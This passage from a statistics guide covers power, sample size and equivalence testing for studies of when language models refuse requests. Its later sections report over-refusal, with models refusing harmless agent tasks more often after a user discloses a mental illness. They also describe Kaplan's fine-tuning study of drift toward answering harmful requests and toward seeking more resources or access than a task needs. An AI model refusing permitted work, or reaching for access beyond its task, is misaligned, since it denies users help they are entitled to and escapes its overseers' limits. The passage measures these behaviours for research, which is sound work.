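Miller's first example sets the sampling variances to zero and the request variance to 1/9. Detecting a 3-point difference then takes 969 questions, so Miller concludes that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000. The 1/9 comes from a case in which both models' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. But the variance of the difference in that case is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 0.5 × 1/12 = 1/12, which lowers the requirement to 727 questions. A variance of 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of one third. About 1,000 questions is still a reasonable rough guide, though the table above shows how much the number depends on the discordant share.

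The second example adds sampling variances of 1/6 in each condition and fixes the number of questions at 198. Raising K from 1 to 10 lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. With the corrected request variance, the same increase in K lowers it from 12.9 to 6.8 points.

These gains are large because evenly spread probabilities include many near 50%, where responses are least predictable. The gains may be quite different in a refusal study. For the running example, the earlier rerun figures imply a request variance of 0.034 and sampling variances of 0.025 in the anonymous condition and 0.030 in the profile condition.

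| Samples per request and condition | Requests needed to detect 3 points | Total responses | Minimum detectable difference with 800 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 777 | 1,554 | 3.0 points |
| 2 | 537 | 2,148 | 2.5 points |
| 5 | 393 | 3,930 | 2.1 points |
| 10 | 345 | 6,900 | 2.0 points |
| No limit | 297 | | 1.8 points |

The first row has 777 requests rather than 783 because Miller's formula uses the same variance for both thresholds. Sampling each request more than once reduces the number of requests needed but increases the total number of responses. If new requests are freely available, one sample per request is always the most efficient choice, because a new request averages out variation both between requests and between responses to the same request, while a repeated sample averages out only the second.

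Repeated sampling helps even less if, for most requests, the model always refuses or always answers, because those requests have no sampling variance. Suppose rerunning either condition of the running example changed the outcome for only 1% of requests, instead of 5% or 6%. Taking ten samples per request would then lower the minimum detectable difference from 3.0 to 2.8 points, but would require ten times as many responses.

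Larsen's results suggest that many harmful requests get the same label on every run. Llama 3.1 8B received the same label in all 20 runs, across four temperatures, for 68% of the prompts. Across the four models tested, an average of 24.9% of prompts changed label at least once, and this fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial answers as refusals. Borderline requests are less stable, so a study that uses only those would benefit more from repeated runs.

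Larsen nevertheless recommends at least three samples per prompt. For Llama, a single sample matched the majority label of all 20 runs for 92.5% of prompts, and the majority of three samples matched it for 95.1%. This is good advice for anyone who needs to know how a model treats each request, but it matters less for an average difference, where errors in opposite directions partly cancel. With the variances above, 800 requests with three samples each give a standard error of 0.81 points, while 2,400 requests with one sample each give 0.61 points from the same number of responses.

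Messing tested this trade-off on a multiple-choice benchmark by dividing a fixed number of model calls in different ways. Asking every question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a design guided by a 30-question pilot. In the pilot-guided design, calls went to new questions first and, once those ran out, to new wordings of the prompt rather than to repeats.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get rid of sampling variance. In the example with evenly spread probabilities, the total variance of a single response is 1/4, including the sampling variance of 1/6 that repetition can reduce. At temperature 0, every probability below 50% becomes 0 and every probability above it becomes 1. The total variance is still 1/4, but all of it is now between questions, and repetition can't reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also shift the average. A request that a model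 refuses 40% of the time at its normal temperature might never be refused at temperature 0, so the study would no longer describe what users experience.

### The cheapest number of samples

New requests do have a cost, since somebody has to write them, check that they are borderline and remove duplicates. Let C be the cost of one new request and c the cost of one more pair of samples for it, one in each condition. A study with R requests and K samples costs R × (C + cK). Substituting Miller's formula for R and minimizing the product gives

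K = √( (sampling variance / request variance) × (C / c) )

where the sampling variance is the sum over both conditions. In the running example, the ratio of the variances is 0.055/0.034 = 1.6. If a new request costs as much as ten pairs of responses, the best K is √16, or 4. The study then needs about 420 requests. If a request costs no more than one pair of responses, the best K is 1.3, so one sample is enough.

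The exact number of samples per request matters little near the optimum. In this example, using three or five instead of four raises the cost by less than 2%, whereas using one raises it by 46%. *Power contours* (2019) offers a similar calculation for the number of participants and trials per participant in psychology and neuroscience experiments. It advises caution in using the single optimal point, partly because studies differ in their constraints and priorities.

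A study can also repeat only some of its requests. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, consider 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each and a budget of 1,100 responses. They run every task once and 220 randomly chosen tasks a second time, selecting all the runs before seeing any results. If the two runs of a task rarely disagree, the remaining runs would probably have agreed too, which justifies a narrower interval for the average over all 4,400 planned runs. Compared with drawing 1,100 of the planned runs at random, this design gave narrower intervals for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 31%.

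These intervals cover only the 880 tasks in the study, so they would suit a company with a fixed list of customer questions. A partial rerun is still worthwhile for a claim about new requests, because it estimates the sampling variance with relatively few extra responses. Rerunning 200 of the 800 requests in both conditions adds 400 responses to the 1,600 and shows whether further repetition would help.

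### How many profiles

A claim about profiles in general has to allow for variation between profiles. Suppose R requests each go to P profiles, with Kₚ samples per profile and Kₐ anonymous samples. The average difference then has the variance

τ²/P + ω²/R + κ²/(RP) + s²ₐ/(RKₐ) + s²ₚ/(RPKₚ)

- τ² is the variance of the average effect between profiles.
- ω² is the variance between requests in the effect of profiles in general.
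- κ² is the variance of effects peculiar to one profile and one request.
- s²ₐ and s²ₚ are the sampling variances, as before.

Messing uses the same kind of formula for test items, prompt wordings and repetitions.

However many requests a study uses, its standard error can't be smaller than τ/√P, so it can detect a difference δ with 80% power only if

P ≥ 7.85 × τ²/δ²

If true effects vary between profiles with a standard deviation of 4 points, detecting an average effect of 3 points requires at least 14 profiles (7.85 × 16/9 = 13.95). With so few profiles, a t distribution is more appropriate, and it raises the minimum to about 16. A study with five such profiles has at most 25% power, however many requests it uses. The same limit applies to psychology experiments in which a sample of people responds to a sample of stimuli. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* shows that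 power in these designs typically does not approach 100% as the number of participants grows without limit.

The minimum leaves almost no room for other sources of error. The next table adds the other terms, using one sample per cell and the variances from the running example. It assumes that half of the request variance of 0.034 applies to all profiles (ω²) and half is specific to each profile (κ²), and it uses the normal distribution for simplicity.

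| Profiles | Requests needed to detect 3 points | Total responses |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 119,000 | 1,790,000 |
| 16 | 3,060 | 52,100 |
| 20 | 1,280 | 26,900 |
| 30 | 710 | 22,000 |
| 50 | 520 | 26,500 |

Going from 14 to 20 profiles reduces the number of requests needed by 99%, and writing six more biographies is usually much easier than writing a thousand more requests. The most efficient design in the table has 30 profiles, about twice the minimum. Many refusal studies instead use hundreds of requests and only a handful of profiles.

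Comparing two identities takes more profiles, because both averages are uncertain. If refusal rates vary by 4 points among biographies of women and by the same amount among biographies of men, detecting a 3-point gap between the two groups requires at least 28 biographies of each. Li and colleagues used five per identity, which was enough for their 32-point gap between liberal and conservative biographies but would be too few to detect a 3-point gap with this much variation. Researchers also have to produce the biographies independently rather than several in one message.

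The value of τ has to come from a pilot or an earlier study, and a small pilot estimates it imprecisely. With five profiles, the 95% interval for a standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. If the estimate is 4 points, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 2.4 to 11.5 points, and the minimum number of profiles could be anywhere from 6 to more than 100. It makes sense to start with 15 or 20 profiles on a moderate number of requests, and then decide whether to write more.

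Researchers do not have to send every request with every profile. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues gave each text only ten of the 135 possible combinations of persona and wording. With all 135, the same number of responses would have covered about 940 texts instead of 12,701. The sparse design is better for estimating averages over texts, but any two personas share only some of the texts, so a comparison between them loses part of the benefit of pairing. In a refusal study, researchers can keep each profile paired with the anonymous condition by sending every request both in that condition and with a random subset of the profiles.

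### More samples for the anonymous condition

The variance formula divides the anonymous sampling variance by R × Kₐ but not by P, so adding profiles does not reduce it.

The best number of anonymous samples depends on the question. If the aim is to compare each of P profiles with the anonymous condition, and the sampling variances are similar, the total variance of the comparisons is proportional to 1/Kₐ + 1/Kₚ. An extra anonymous sample costs one response per request, while an extra sample for every profile costs P. For a fixed number of requests and responses, the variance is smallest when

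Kₐ = √P × Kₚ

With the running example's 12 profiles, this means three or four anonymous samples for every profile sample. Using four lowers the standard error of each comparison from 1.06 to 0.94 points and raises the number of responses per request from 13 to 16. Collecting the additional responses from new requests instead would lower the standard error to 0.95 points, so precision alone is no reason to prefer extra anonymous samples. However, they need no new requests, and they reduce the shared noise that can make many profiles look harmful at once.

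If the aim is instead to estimate the average effect over all profiles, the anonymous condition needs even more samples. The P profiles together supply P × Kₚ samples per request, and for a fixed number of requests the difference is most precise when the anonymous condition has roughly as many. If researchers can use more requests with fewer samples of each, a smaller Kₐ is best. In the design with 20 profiles, raising Kₐ from one to five lowers the number of requests from 1,280 to about 700 and the total number of responses by 35%. Raising it from five to ten lowers the number of requests by another 70 but increases the total number of responses.

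### The cost of clustering and of correction

If requests come in groups, the required number must be multiplied by the design effect of the paired differences. With the earlier design effect of 2.4 (eight variants per template and an ICC of 0.2), the 783 requests become about 1,880, from 235 templates. The number of templates matters more than the number of variants. Two variants per template would require 470 templates but only 940 requests. However many variants each template has, at least 157 templates (783 × 0.2) would be needed. For a pilot, Miller recommends drawing whole clusters, since single requests from many templates can't show how similar variants of the same template are.

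Kotawala compared the models ranked fourth and fifth on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Their scores differed by 6.61 points. If the questions were independent, 432 would be enough to detect a difference of that size. But the gap varied by subject, which gave the differences an ICC of 0.036. Because subjects have an average of about 859 questions, even this small ICC produces a design effect of 31.5 and raises the requirement to 13,621 questions, more than the benchmark contains.

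The required 13,621 questions amount to about 16 subjects at 859 questions each. Adding questions to the existing 14 subjects would not be enough, however many were added, because at this ICC the variation between subjects would still be too large. The estimate is also imprecise because it comes from only 14 clusters. When Kotawala resampled the subjects, the requirement ranged from 7,546 to 17,672 questions and exceeded the size of the benchmark in 55% of the resamples.

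Which number applies depends on the claim. Under the rule of Abadie and colleagues, a comparison limited to these 14 subjects needs no clustering by subject, so 432 is roughly right. The 13,621 applies to a claim about subjects in general. Kotawala presents the analysis as a sensitivity test and also tried other groupings. Of nine pairs of neighbors in the ranking, four needed more questions than the benchmark has when all questions were treated as independent. The count was six with clustering by subject, five with each subject split in half, and nine with clustering by four difficulty levels. Researchers should therefore choose the clusters for a refusal study based on how they produced the requests, before they see which choice gives a convenient answer.

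Testing many profiles also raises the requirement, because a stricter cut-off replaces the 1.96. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests, each p-value must be below 0.0025, which corresponds to 3.02 standard errors. The number of requests grows by a factor of

(3.02 + 0.84)² / (1.96 + 0.84)² = 1.9

A Bonferroni correction multiplies the number of requests needed per comparison by 1.75 for 12 tests and, as Kotawala calculates, by 2.11 for 40. The factor grows more slowly as tests are added, so going from one profile to 20 raises this number far more than going from 20 to 40. Holm's procedure never needs more requests than Bonferroni, and Dunnett's test for 12 profiles lowers the factor from 1.75 to 1.66.

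The increases in sample size from clustering and from correcting for multiple comparisons multiply. A study that wants to detect 3 points for each of 20 profiles, with a discordant share of 9% and eight variants per template, needs about 783 × 2.4 × 1.9, or nearly 3,600 requests from 450 templates. Researchers who can't run that many can name one main comparison in advance, write fewer variants per template, or settle for detecting only a larger difference. With the original 800 requests, clustering and correction would raise the minimum detectable difference from 3.0 to about 6.3 points.

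### Selecting requests near the refusal boundary

Leaving out requests that never flip saves money. Suppose half of the 800 requests in the running example could never flip. Without them, the same 48 and 24 flips come from 400 requests. The difference doubles to 6 points, the discordant share doubles to 18%, and the number of requests needed for 80% power falls from about 780 to 390. Kübler and colleagues show that, in general, removing only requests that can't flip leaves the ratio of the difference to its standard error unchanged. The gain in power comes from spending the money saved on more borderline requests.

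Borderline requests also tend to show larger effects in percentage points, as the conversion from log-odds showed. If a profile adds 0.2 to the log-odds of refusal and all requests in a study have the same propensity, detecting the effect takes about 1,570 requests at an anonymous propensity of 50%, 2,310 at 20% and more than 18,000 at 2%. (Pairing does not help here, because the requests do not differ from one another.)

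Li and colleagues selected requests in this way, using 22 trial personas. If the personas made no difference and each gave one response, a request refused with probability p would pass their filter, which requires at least one refusal but not 22, with probability 1 − p²² − (1 − p)²². This is 99% for a request refused 20% of the time, 68% for one refused 5% of the time, and 20% for one refused 1% of the time. The filter therefore removes nearly all requests that never vary, but lets through some that rarely vary.

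Screening also requires responses, and Kübler and colleagues had to run all 12,032 questions ten times. Keeping only the questions that passed raised the share that flipped in a later comparison from 15.5% to 24.4%. Each later run then needed about 5,200 fewer responses, so it would take about 23 runs to save as many responses as the screening used. Screening is therefore worthwhile for a set of requests that many studies or profiles will share, but not for a single comparison.

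A difference measured on selected requests describes only those requests, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not generalize to other sets. Researchers can make such a result easier to interpret by reporting how many candidate requests they screened. If they kept half the candidates and the rest truly can't flip, the difference across all the candidates is half the measured difference.

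Selection can also create a false difference if researchers select requests using the same responses they later analyze. Suppose they keep only the 160 requests in the running example that the model refused when the user was anonymous, which makes the anonymous refusal rate 100% by construction. With the profile, the model refused 136 of these requests, or 85%, so the profile appears to reduce refusals by 15 points although it raises them by 3 points overall. Some of the anonymous refusals were chance results that a second sample would not repeat. Researchers should screen requests using separate responses, discard those responses afterward, and treat both conditions alike in the screening.

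Screening increases the number of samples, K, that the formula gives as most efficient, for two reasons. Borderline requests have propensities well away from 0% and 100%, so their sampling variance is high and repeated samples are more useful. Each request that survives screening also takes more effort to find.

### Simulating a planned study

The formulas are hard to apply when a study has clusters of unequal size, sparse pairing of requests and profiles, and a stepwise correction. Simulation handles all of these at once. The researcher generates many datasets with a known effect, runs the planned analysis on each, and counts how often the effect is detected.

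1. Fix the design: the number of templates, variants, profiles and samples, the test, and the correction for multiple tests.
2. Give each request an anonymous refusal propensity. The simplest method is to draw from the propensities estimated in a pilot, which preserves the share of requests that the model always refuses or always answers.
3. Draw an effect for each profile, template and request, with the standard deviations found in the pilot, and add these effects to the average effect on the log-odds scale.
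4. Convert the log-odds to probabilities and average the differences. Adjust the average effect until the difference equals the target, such as 3 points.
5. Generate every response as a refusal or an answer with the resulting probability.
6. Run the complete planned analysis on these responses, including the clustering and the correction, and record whether the result is significant.
7. Repeat steps 2, 3, 5 and 6 at least 1,000 times, keeping the average effect from step 4. The share of significant results is the power.
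8. Repeat the whole procedure with a target of zero. About 5% of the results should now be significant.
9. Change the number of requests, profiles or samples and compare the costs of the designs that reach 80%.

With 1,000 repetitions and a true power of 80%, the estimated power has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, which is precise enough for most decisions. If the claim covers profiles in general, step 3 must draw new profiles in every repetition. Reusing the same profiles gives the power for a claim about those profiles only, which can be much higher.

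Step 8 is worth the extra time because an analysis that ignores clustering will appear to have high power. If the test is significant in 30% of simulations with no effect, the analysis is flawed, and adding more requests will not fix it.

A simulation can mislead if its assumptions are wrong. For example, estimating propensities from three samples per request produces only the values 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and exaggerates how much requests differ. Chandrahas's software includes a ready-made simulation in which one number sets how much of the difficulty two models share, but Chandrahas describes that setting as indicative only. Researchers should run the simulation with at least two sets of plausible values, such as standard deviations between profiles of 2 and 6 points. With an average effect of 3 points, the first requires at least 4 profiles and the second at least 32, before any allowance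 for the t distribution. If the study can include only ten profiles, it is better to know before collecting the data that the conclusion will apply only to those ten.

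## What a non-significant or barely significant difference shows

In the running example with 12 profiles, the model refuses 172 requests with one of the profiles and 160 when the user is anonymous. The difference is 1.5 percentage points (p = 0.16), with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 3.6 points. The estimate lies halfway between no increase and an increase of 3 points, so the data fit both equally well. The result therefore doesn't show that this profile leaves refusals unchanged.

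The mistake is even easier to make with a small study. With 200 requests and the same 9% share of discordant pairs, the result would be non-significant about 70% of the time if the true difference were 3 points, and 95% of the time if there were no difference. A non-significant result is therefore only weak evidence against a 3-point difference.

### The interval and the minimum detectable difference

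Researchers should report both the confidence interval and the minimum detectable difference, because neither can replace the other.

The minimum detectable difference is not an upper limit on the true difference. It is 3.0 points for all 12 comparisons in the running example, but their intervals differ. The interval for the profile with 158 refusals runs from −2.3 to 1.8 points, which excludes a 3-point increase, while the interval for the profile with 172 refusals includes one. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, give an example in which the estimate is 2 and the 95% interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01. The interval includes 4, even though the test had a 97% chance of detecting a true value of 4.

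### Power computed from the observed difference

Some researchers respond to a non-significant result by calculating "observed power", which is how often the test would be significant if the true difference equaled the estimate. Hoenig and Heisey found articles in 19 applied journals that recommended calculating power after the experiment.

The calculation adds nothing to the p-value. If z is the estimate divided by its standard error, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, then

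observed power = Φ(|z| − 1.96) + Φ(−|z| − 1.96)

Observed power depends only on z, which also determines the p-value. A p-value of 0.05 gives an observed power of about 50%, and larger p-values give less.

Observed power can also lead to absurd conclusions. People usually treat a non-significant result as better evidence of no effect when power was high. Observed power is 29% for the profile with 172 refusals (p = 0.16) and 6% for the one with 158 (p = 0.81). The profile with 172 refusals would therefore be the better evidence that profiles don't matter, even though it has the larger difference and the smaller p-value. Hoenig and Heisey call this the "power approach paradox".

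Replication Index's *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016) accepts that observed power is often uninformative for a single test, but objects to extending the argument to all power calculations that use observed effects. That objection doesn't help interpret a single non-significant comparison.

### Equivalence tests

To show that a profile makes little difference, researchers have to start from the null hypothesis that it makes a meaningful one. They choose a margin Δ, the smallest difference that would matter, and the null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least Δ in either direction. Rejecting this hypothesis supports the claim that the difference is smaller than Δ.

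The standard method, which Donald Schuirmann described in 1987, consists of two one-sided tests. With d for the estimated difference and SE for its standard error, both conditions must hold:

- (d + Δ) / SE ≥ 1.645, which rules out a decrease of Δ or more
- (Δ − d) / SE ≥ 1.645, which rules out an increase of Δ or more

This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely between −Δ and Δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test has a 5% error rate on its own side. If the true difference is exactly Δ, the second test wrongly passes 5% of the time, and requiring the first test to pass as well cannot raise that rate.

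The table applies a 3-point margin to four of the 12 profiles.

| Refusals with the profile | Difference | p-value for no difference | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 184 | 3.0 points | 0.005 | 1.3 to 4.7 | Different from zero |
| 172 | 1.5 points | 0.16 | −0.2 to 3.2 | Inconclusive |
| 168 | 1.0 point | 0.35 | −0.7 to 2.7 | Equivalent |
| 158 | −0.25 points | 0.81 | −2.0 to 1.5 | Equivalent |

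A difference can also be significant and equivalent. If a study of 8,000 requests found a 1-point difference, the p-value would be 0.003 and the 90% interval would be about 0.4 to 1.6 points. The profile would have a real effect, but it would be smaller than the margin.

Under an older rule, researchers conclude that there is no effect when the result is non-significant and the power to detect Δ was high. Hoenig and Heisey point out that this rule gets harder to satisfy as the data get more precise. With 8,000 requests, any estimate above 0.7 points is significant and fails the rule, but estimates up to 2.4 points pass the equivalence test.

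If the true difference is zero, 80% of estimates fall within 1.28 standard errors of it. For 80% power, the margin must therefore be 1.645 + 1.28 = 2.93 standard errors, which gives

R = 8.57 × ψ / Δ²

where ψ is the discordant share. With a 3-point margin and 9% discordant pairs, this is about 860 requests. A 1-point margin would take about 7,700. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes no difference at all. If the profile really adds 1 point, showing that the effect is below 3 points takes about 1,390 requests. With fewer than about 270 requests, the 90% interval is wider than the whole range from −3 to 3 points, so the study can't show equivalence whatever it finds.

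### Who chooses the margin

Researchers have to choose the equivalence margin by judgment, and a wide enough margin makes almost any model look fair. They should therefore set it before they see the data and explain why a difference smaller than the margin would not matter.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) tested whether cheaper ways of running a language model make its responses worse, with another model grading the responses from 1 to 7. The study set a margin of 0.3 grade points in advance, because this was the smallest difference the pilot could resolve and because it was below any effect that the grading model had flagged as noticeable. The second reason is better, since what a pilot can resolve depends on its size and has no bearing on which differences matter to users.

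One of Kaplan's conditions tested as both significantly different and equivalent. It used a faster way of generating text that provably leaves the distribution of responses unchanged, apart from rounding errors. For a Llama model, the measured change was −0.14 grade points, with a 95% interval from −0.27 to −0.01.

For refusals, the margin should depend on how much refusals burden users and on the starting rate. An increase of 3 points means 30 more refusals per 1,000 requests. That is a modest change if the model already refuses 20% of requests, but it more than doubles a rate of 2%. A company that wants to claim equal treatment benefits from a wide margin, so it makes sense for a regulator, or people from the groups concerned, to help set it. Hoenig and Heisey note that in public health and regulation, wrongly concluding that there is no difference is often the more serious error.

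### A null test and bounds on "no change"

A second study, Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (October 2026), shows how to report non-significant results. "Disposition drift" means a change in a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and compared them with versions trained only on correct advice. The tests included 35 harmful requests and 30 questions about whether a model would seek more resources or access than its task needs. Each question was asked in six wordings.

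Every version answered every prompt twice, so Kaplan could run a null test by comparing each version with itself, where the true difference is zero. The 95% interval excluded zero for 2 of 40 versions on the self-interest questions, as expected by chance, and for none on the harmful requests.

The refusal results show that a non-significant difference can be weak evidence of no effect. Training on correct advice lowered the refusal rate of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, from 87% to 79% when the model reasoned before answering. This 8-point drop was not statistically significant, but with 35 requests the study could not reliably detect differences smaller than 11 to 23 points. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the same training lowered the refusal rate by 31 points.

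For each null result on self-interest, Kaplan reports the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval. When three quarters of the training answers were harmful and reasoning was on, the share of acceptable answers fell by 1.2 points, with a bound of 2.9 points. When a quarter were harmful and reasoning was off, the share fell by 4.7 points, which was also not significant, but the bound was 9.2 points.

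The earlier study fixed its bounds in advance, but Kaplan calculated this study's bounds after the experiments. The reference value of 5 points came from planning but was not a formal commitment. The lack of advance commitment matters less here than it would for a pass-or-fail claim, because readers can compare the published bounds with their own margin.

The bound of 2.9 points leaves out variation between servers, which was up to about 3 points for the unmodified model. The bound also applies only to the setting tested. With reasoning off, the same model's rate of acceptable answers was 30 points lower than that of the version trained on correct advice.

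### Why significant estimates tend to be too large

Suppose a profile truly adds 1 point and the standard error is 1.06 points, as in the running example. The power is then only about 16%. An estimate must be at least 2.1 points to be significant, so every significant estimate is at least twice the true difference. Significant estimates average 2.6 times the true difference, and about 1% of them have the wrong sign.

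Andrew Gelman and John Carlin, who described this problem in 2014, recommend calculating the likely exaggeration from a plausible true effect, taken from earlier research or subject knowledge. Using the study's own estimate would be circular, as it is with observed power. The exaggeration is small when power is high. In the running example, a true difference of 3 points gives 80% power, and significant estimates average 3.4 points.

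Selecting the largest effects adds to the exaggeration. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven kinds of behavior and found that self-interest dropped by about 18 points, with an interval from 7 to 30. This was one of the two clearest changes, so Kaplan wrote new questions for it. On the new questions, the drop was 12 points.

A barely significant result also differs less from a non-significant one than the labels suggest. In the running example, the profile with 178 refusals has a p-value of 0.034 and the one with 172 has a p-value of 0.16. Comparing the two profiles directly gives a difference of 0.75 percentage points and a p-value of 0.48, so these results don't support reporting that the first profile affects refusals and the second doesn't.

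### Mental-health disclosure on 176 agent tasks

All of these problems arise in Yildirim's study. It tested eight models on harmful and harmless versions of the 176 tasks, under the same three biography conditions. A task counted as refused if the model refused at any point while working on it. The table shows some of the results. The last three columns compare the disclosure with the bland biography.

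| Model and tasks | No biography | Bland biography | With disclosure | Change | p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, harmless | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% | +8.0 points | 0.013 | 0.10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, harmless | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% | +4.5 points | 0.077 | 0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, harmless | 11.4% | 13.1% | 15.9% | +2.8 points | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek 3.2, harmful | 47.7% | 56.8% | 61.9% | +5.1 points | 0.064 | 0.37 |
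| GPT 5.2, harmful | 48.9% | 52.8% | 59.1% | +6.2 points | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, harmful | 35.2% | 38.1% | 43.2% | +5.1 points | 0.093 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, harmful | 94.3% | 94.9% | 95.5% | +0.6 points | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Yildirim used exact McNemar tests and a Benjamini-Hochberg correction across the eight models, separately for each comparison and type of task. After correction, adding the disclosure to the biography had no significant effect on refusals of harmless or harmful tasks for any model. The difference between a biography with the disclosure and no biography was significant for Opus and Haiku on harmless tasks, and for DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Flash on harmful ones. But that difference includes the effect of having any biography, which was significant by itself for Opus, Haiku and DeepSeek.

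The study could easily have missed an effect of 3 or 4 points, so its non-significant results do not show that the disclosure is harmless. For Sonnet on harmless tasks, the published change and p-value imply that 10 tasks flipped to refusal and 5 flipped to an attempt. The 95% interval for the change in refusal rate runs from −1.5 to 7.1 points. If 10% of pairs are discordant, the minimum detectable difference with 176 tasks is 6.7 points, and correcting for eight tests can raise it to 8.5 points.

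Across all eight models and both types of task, the disclosure raised refusals in 12 of 16 comparisons, by an average of about 2 points. This is weak evidence of a small effect, because the 16 comparisons share tasks and wording and so are not independent. Averaging the models' differences for each task and testing those averages would use the data better.

The 8-point change for Opus is probably larger than the true effect. It is the largest of the 16 changes, and it comes from 21 flips in one direction and 7 in the other. If the true effect were 3 points, a design with this many flips would have about 17% power, and the estimates that reached significance would average 7.5 points.

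The 176 tasks are also unlikely to be independent. They come from *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), which has 110 harmful base tasks for agents. Each has four variants, which differ in whether they give details and whether they hint at which tool to use first. Yildirim's set is presumably 44 base tasks in four variants, since 176 is four times 44. This is an inference, because *AgentHarm* lists a public test set of 264.

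The table shows how much this could matter. It uses McNemar's chi-square for Opus, which gives a slightly lower p-value than the exact test.

| ICC of the differences | Design effect | Minimum detectable difference with 10% discordant | p-value for Opus, disclosure against bland biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 6.7 points | 0.008 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 8.4 points | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 10.6 points | 0.09 |
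| 1 | 4.0 | 13.4 points | 0.19 |

Calculating the actual ICC would require results for individual tasks. The 18-point rise for Opus from no biography to the disclosure is more robust. Its published p-value is below 0.001, and it would stay below 0.05 before correction even with an ICC of 0.5.

Each condition also has only one wording, a problem that more tasks would not solve. Suppose the effect varied between sentences disclosing a mental illness, with a standard deviation of 4 points. For a claim about disclosure in general, the standard error for Opus would then rise from 2.9 to 5.0 points, and the p-value would be 0.11 even without accounting for clustering.

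Yildirim acknowledges this limitation and tested two other sentences on three of the models, one about a chronic health condition and one about a physical disability. Neither significantly changed refusals after correction. Yildirim suggests that some effects may be specific to mental health, partly because only the mental-health sentence significantly lowered scores for completing harmless tasks, which it did for DeepSeek and Sonnet. In a direct comparison, scores with the mental-health sentence differed significantly from scores with the chronic-condition sentence for DeepSeek but not for Sonnet. Both models' drops in score were significant in this follow-up, which corrected for three models, but not in the main analysis, which corrected for eight.
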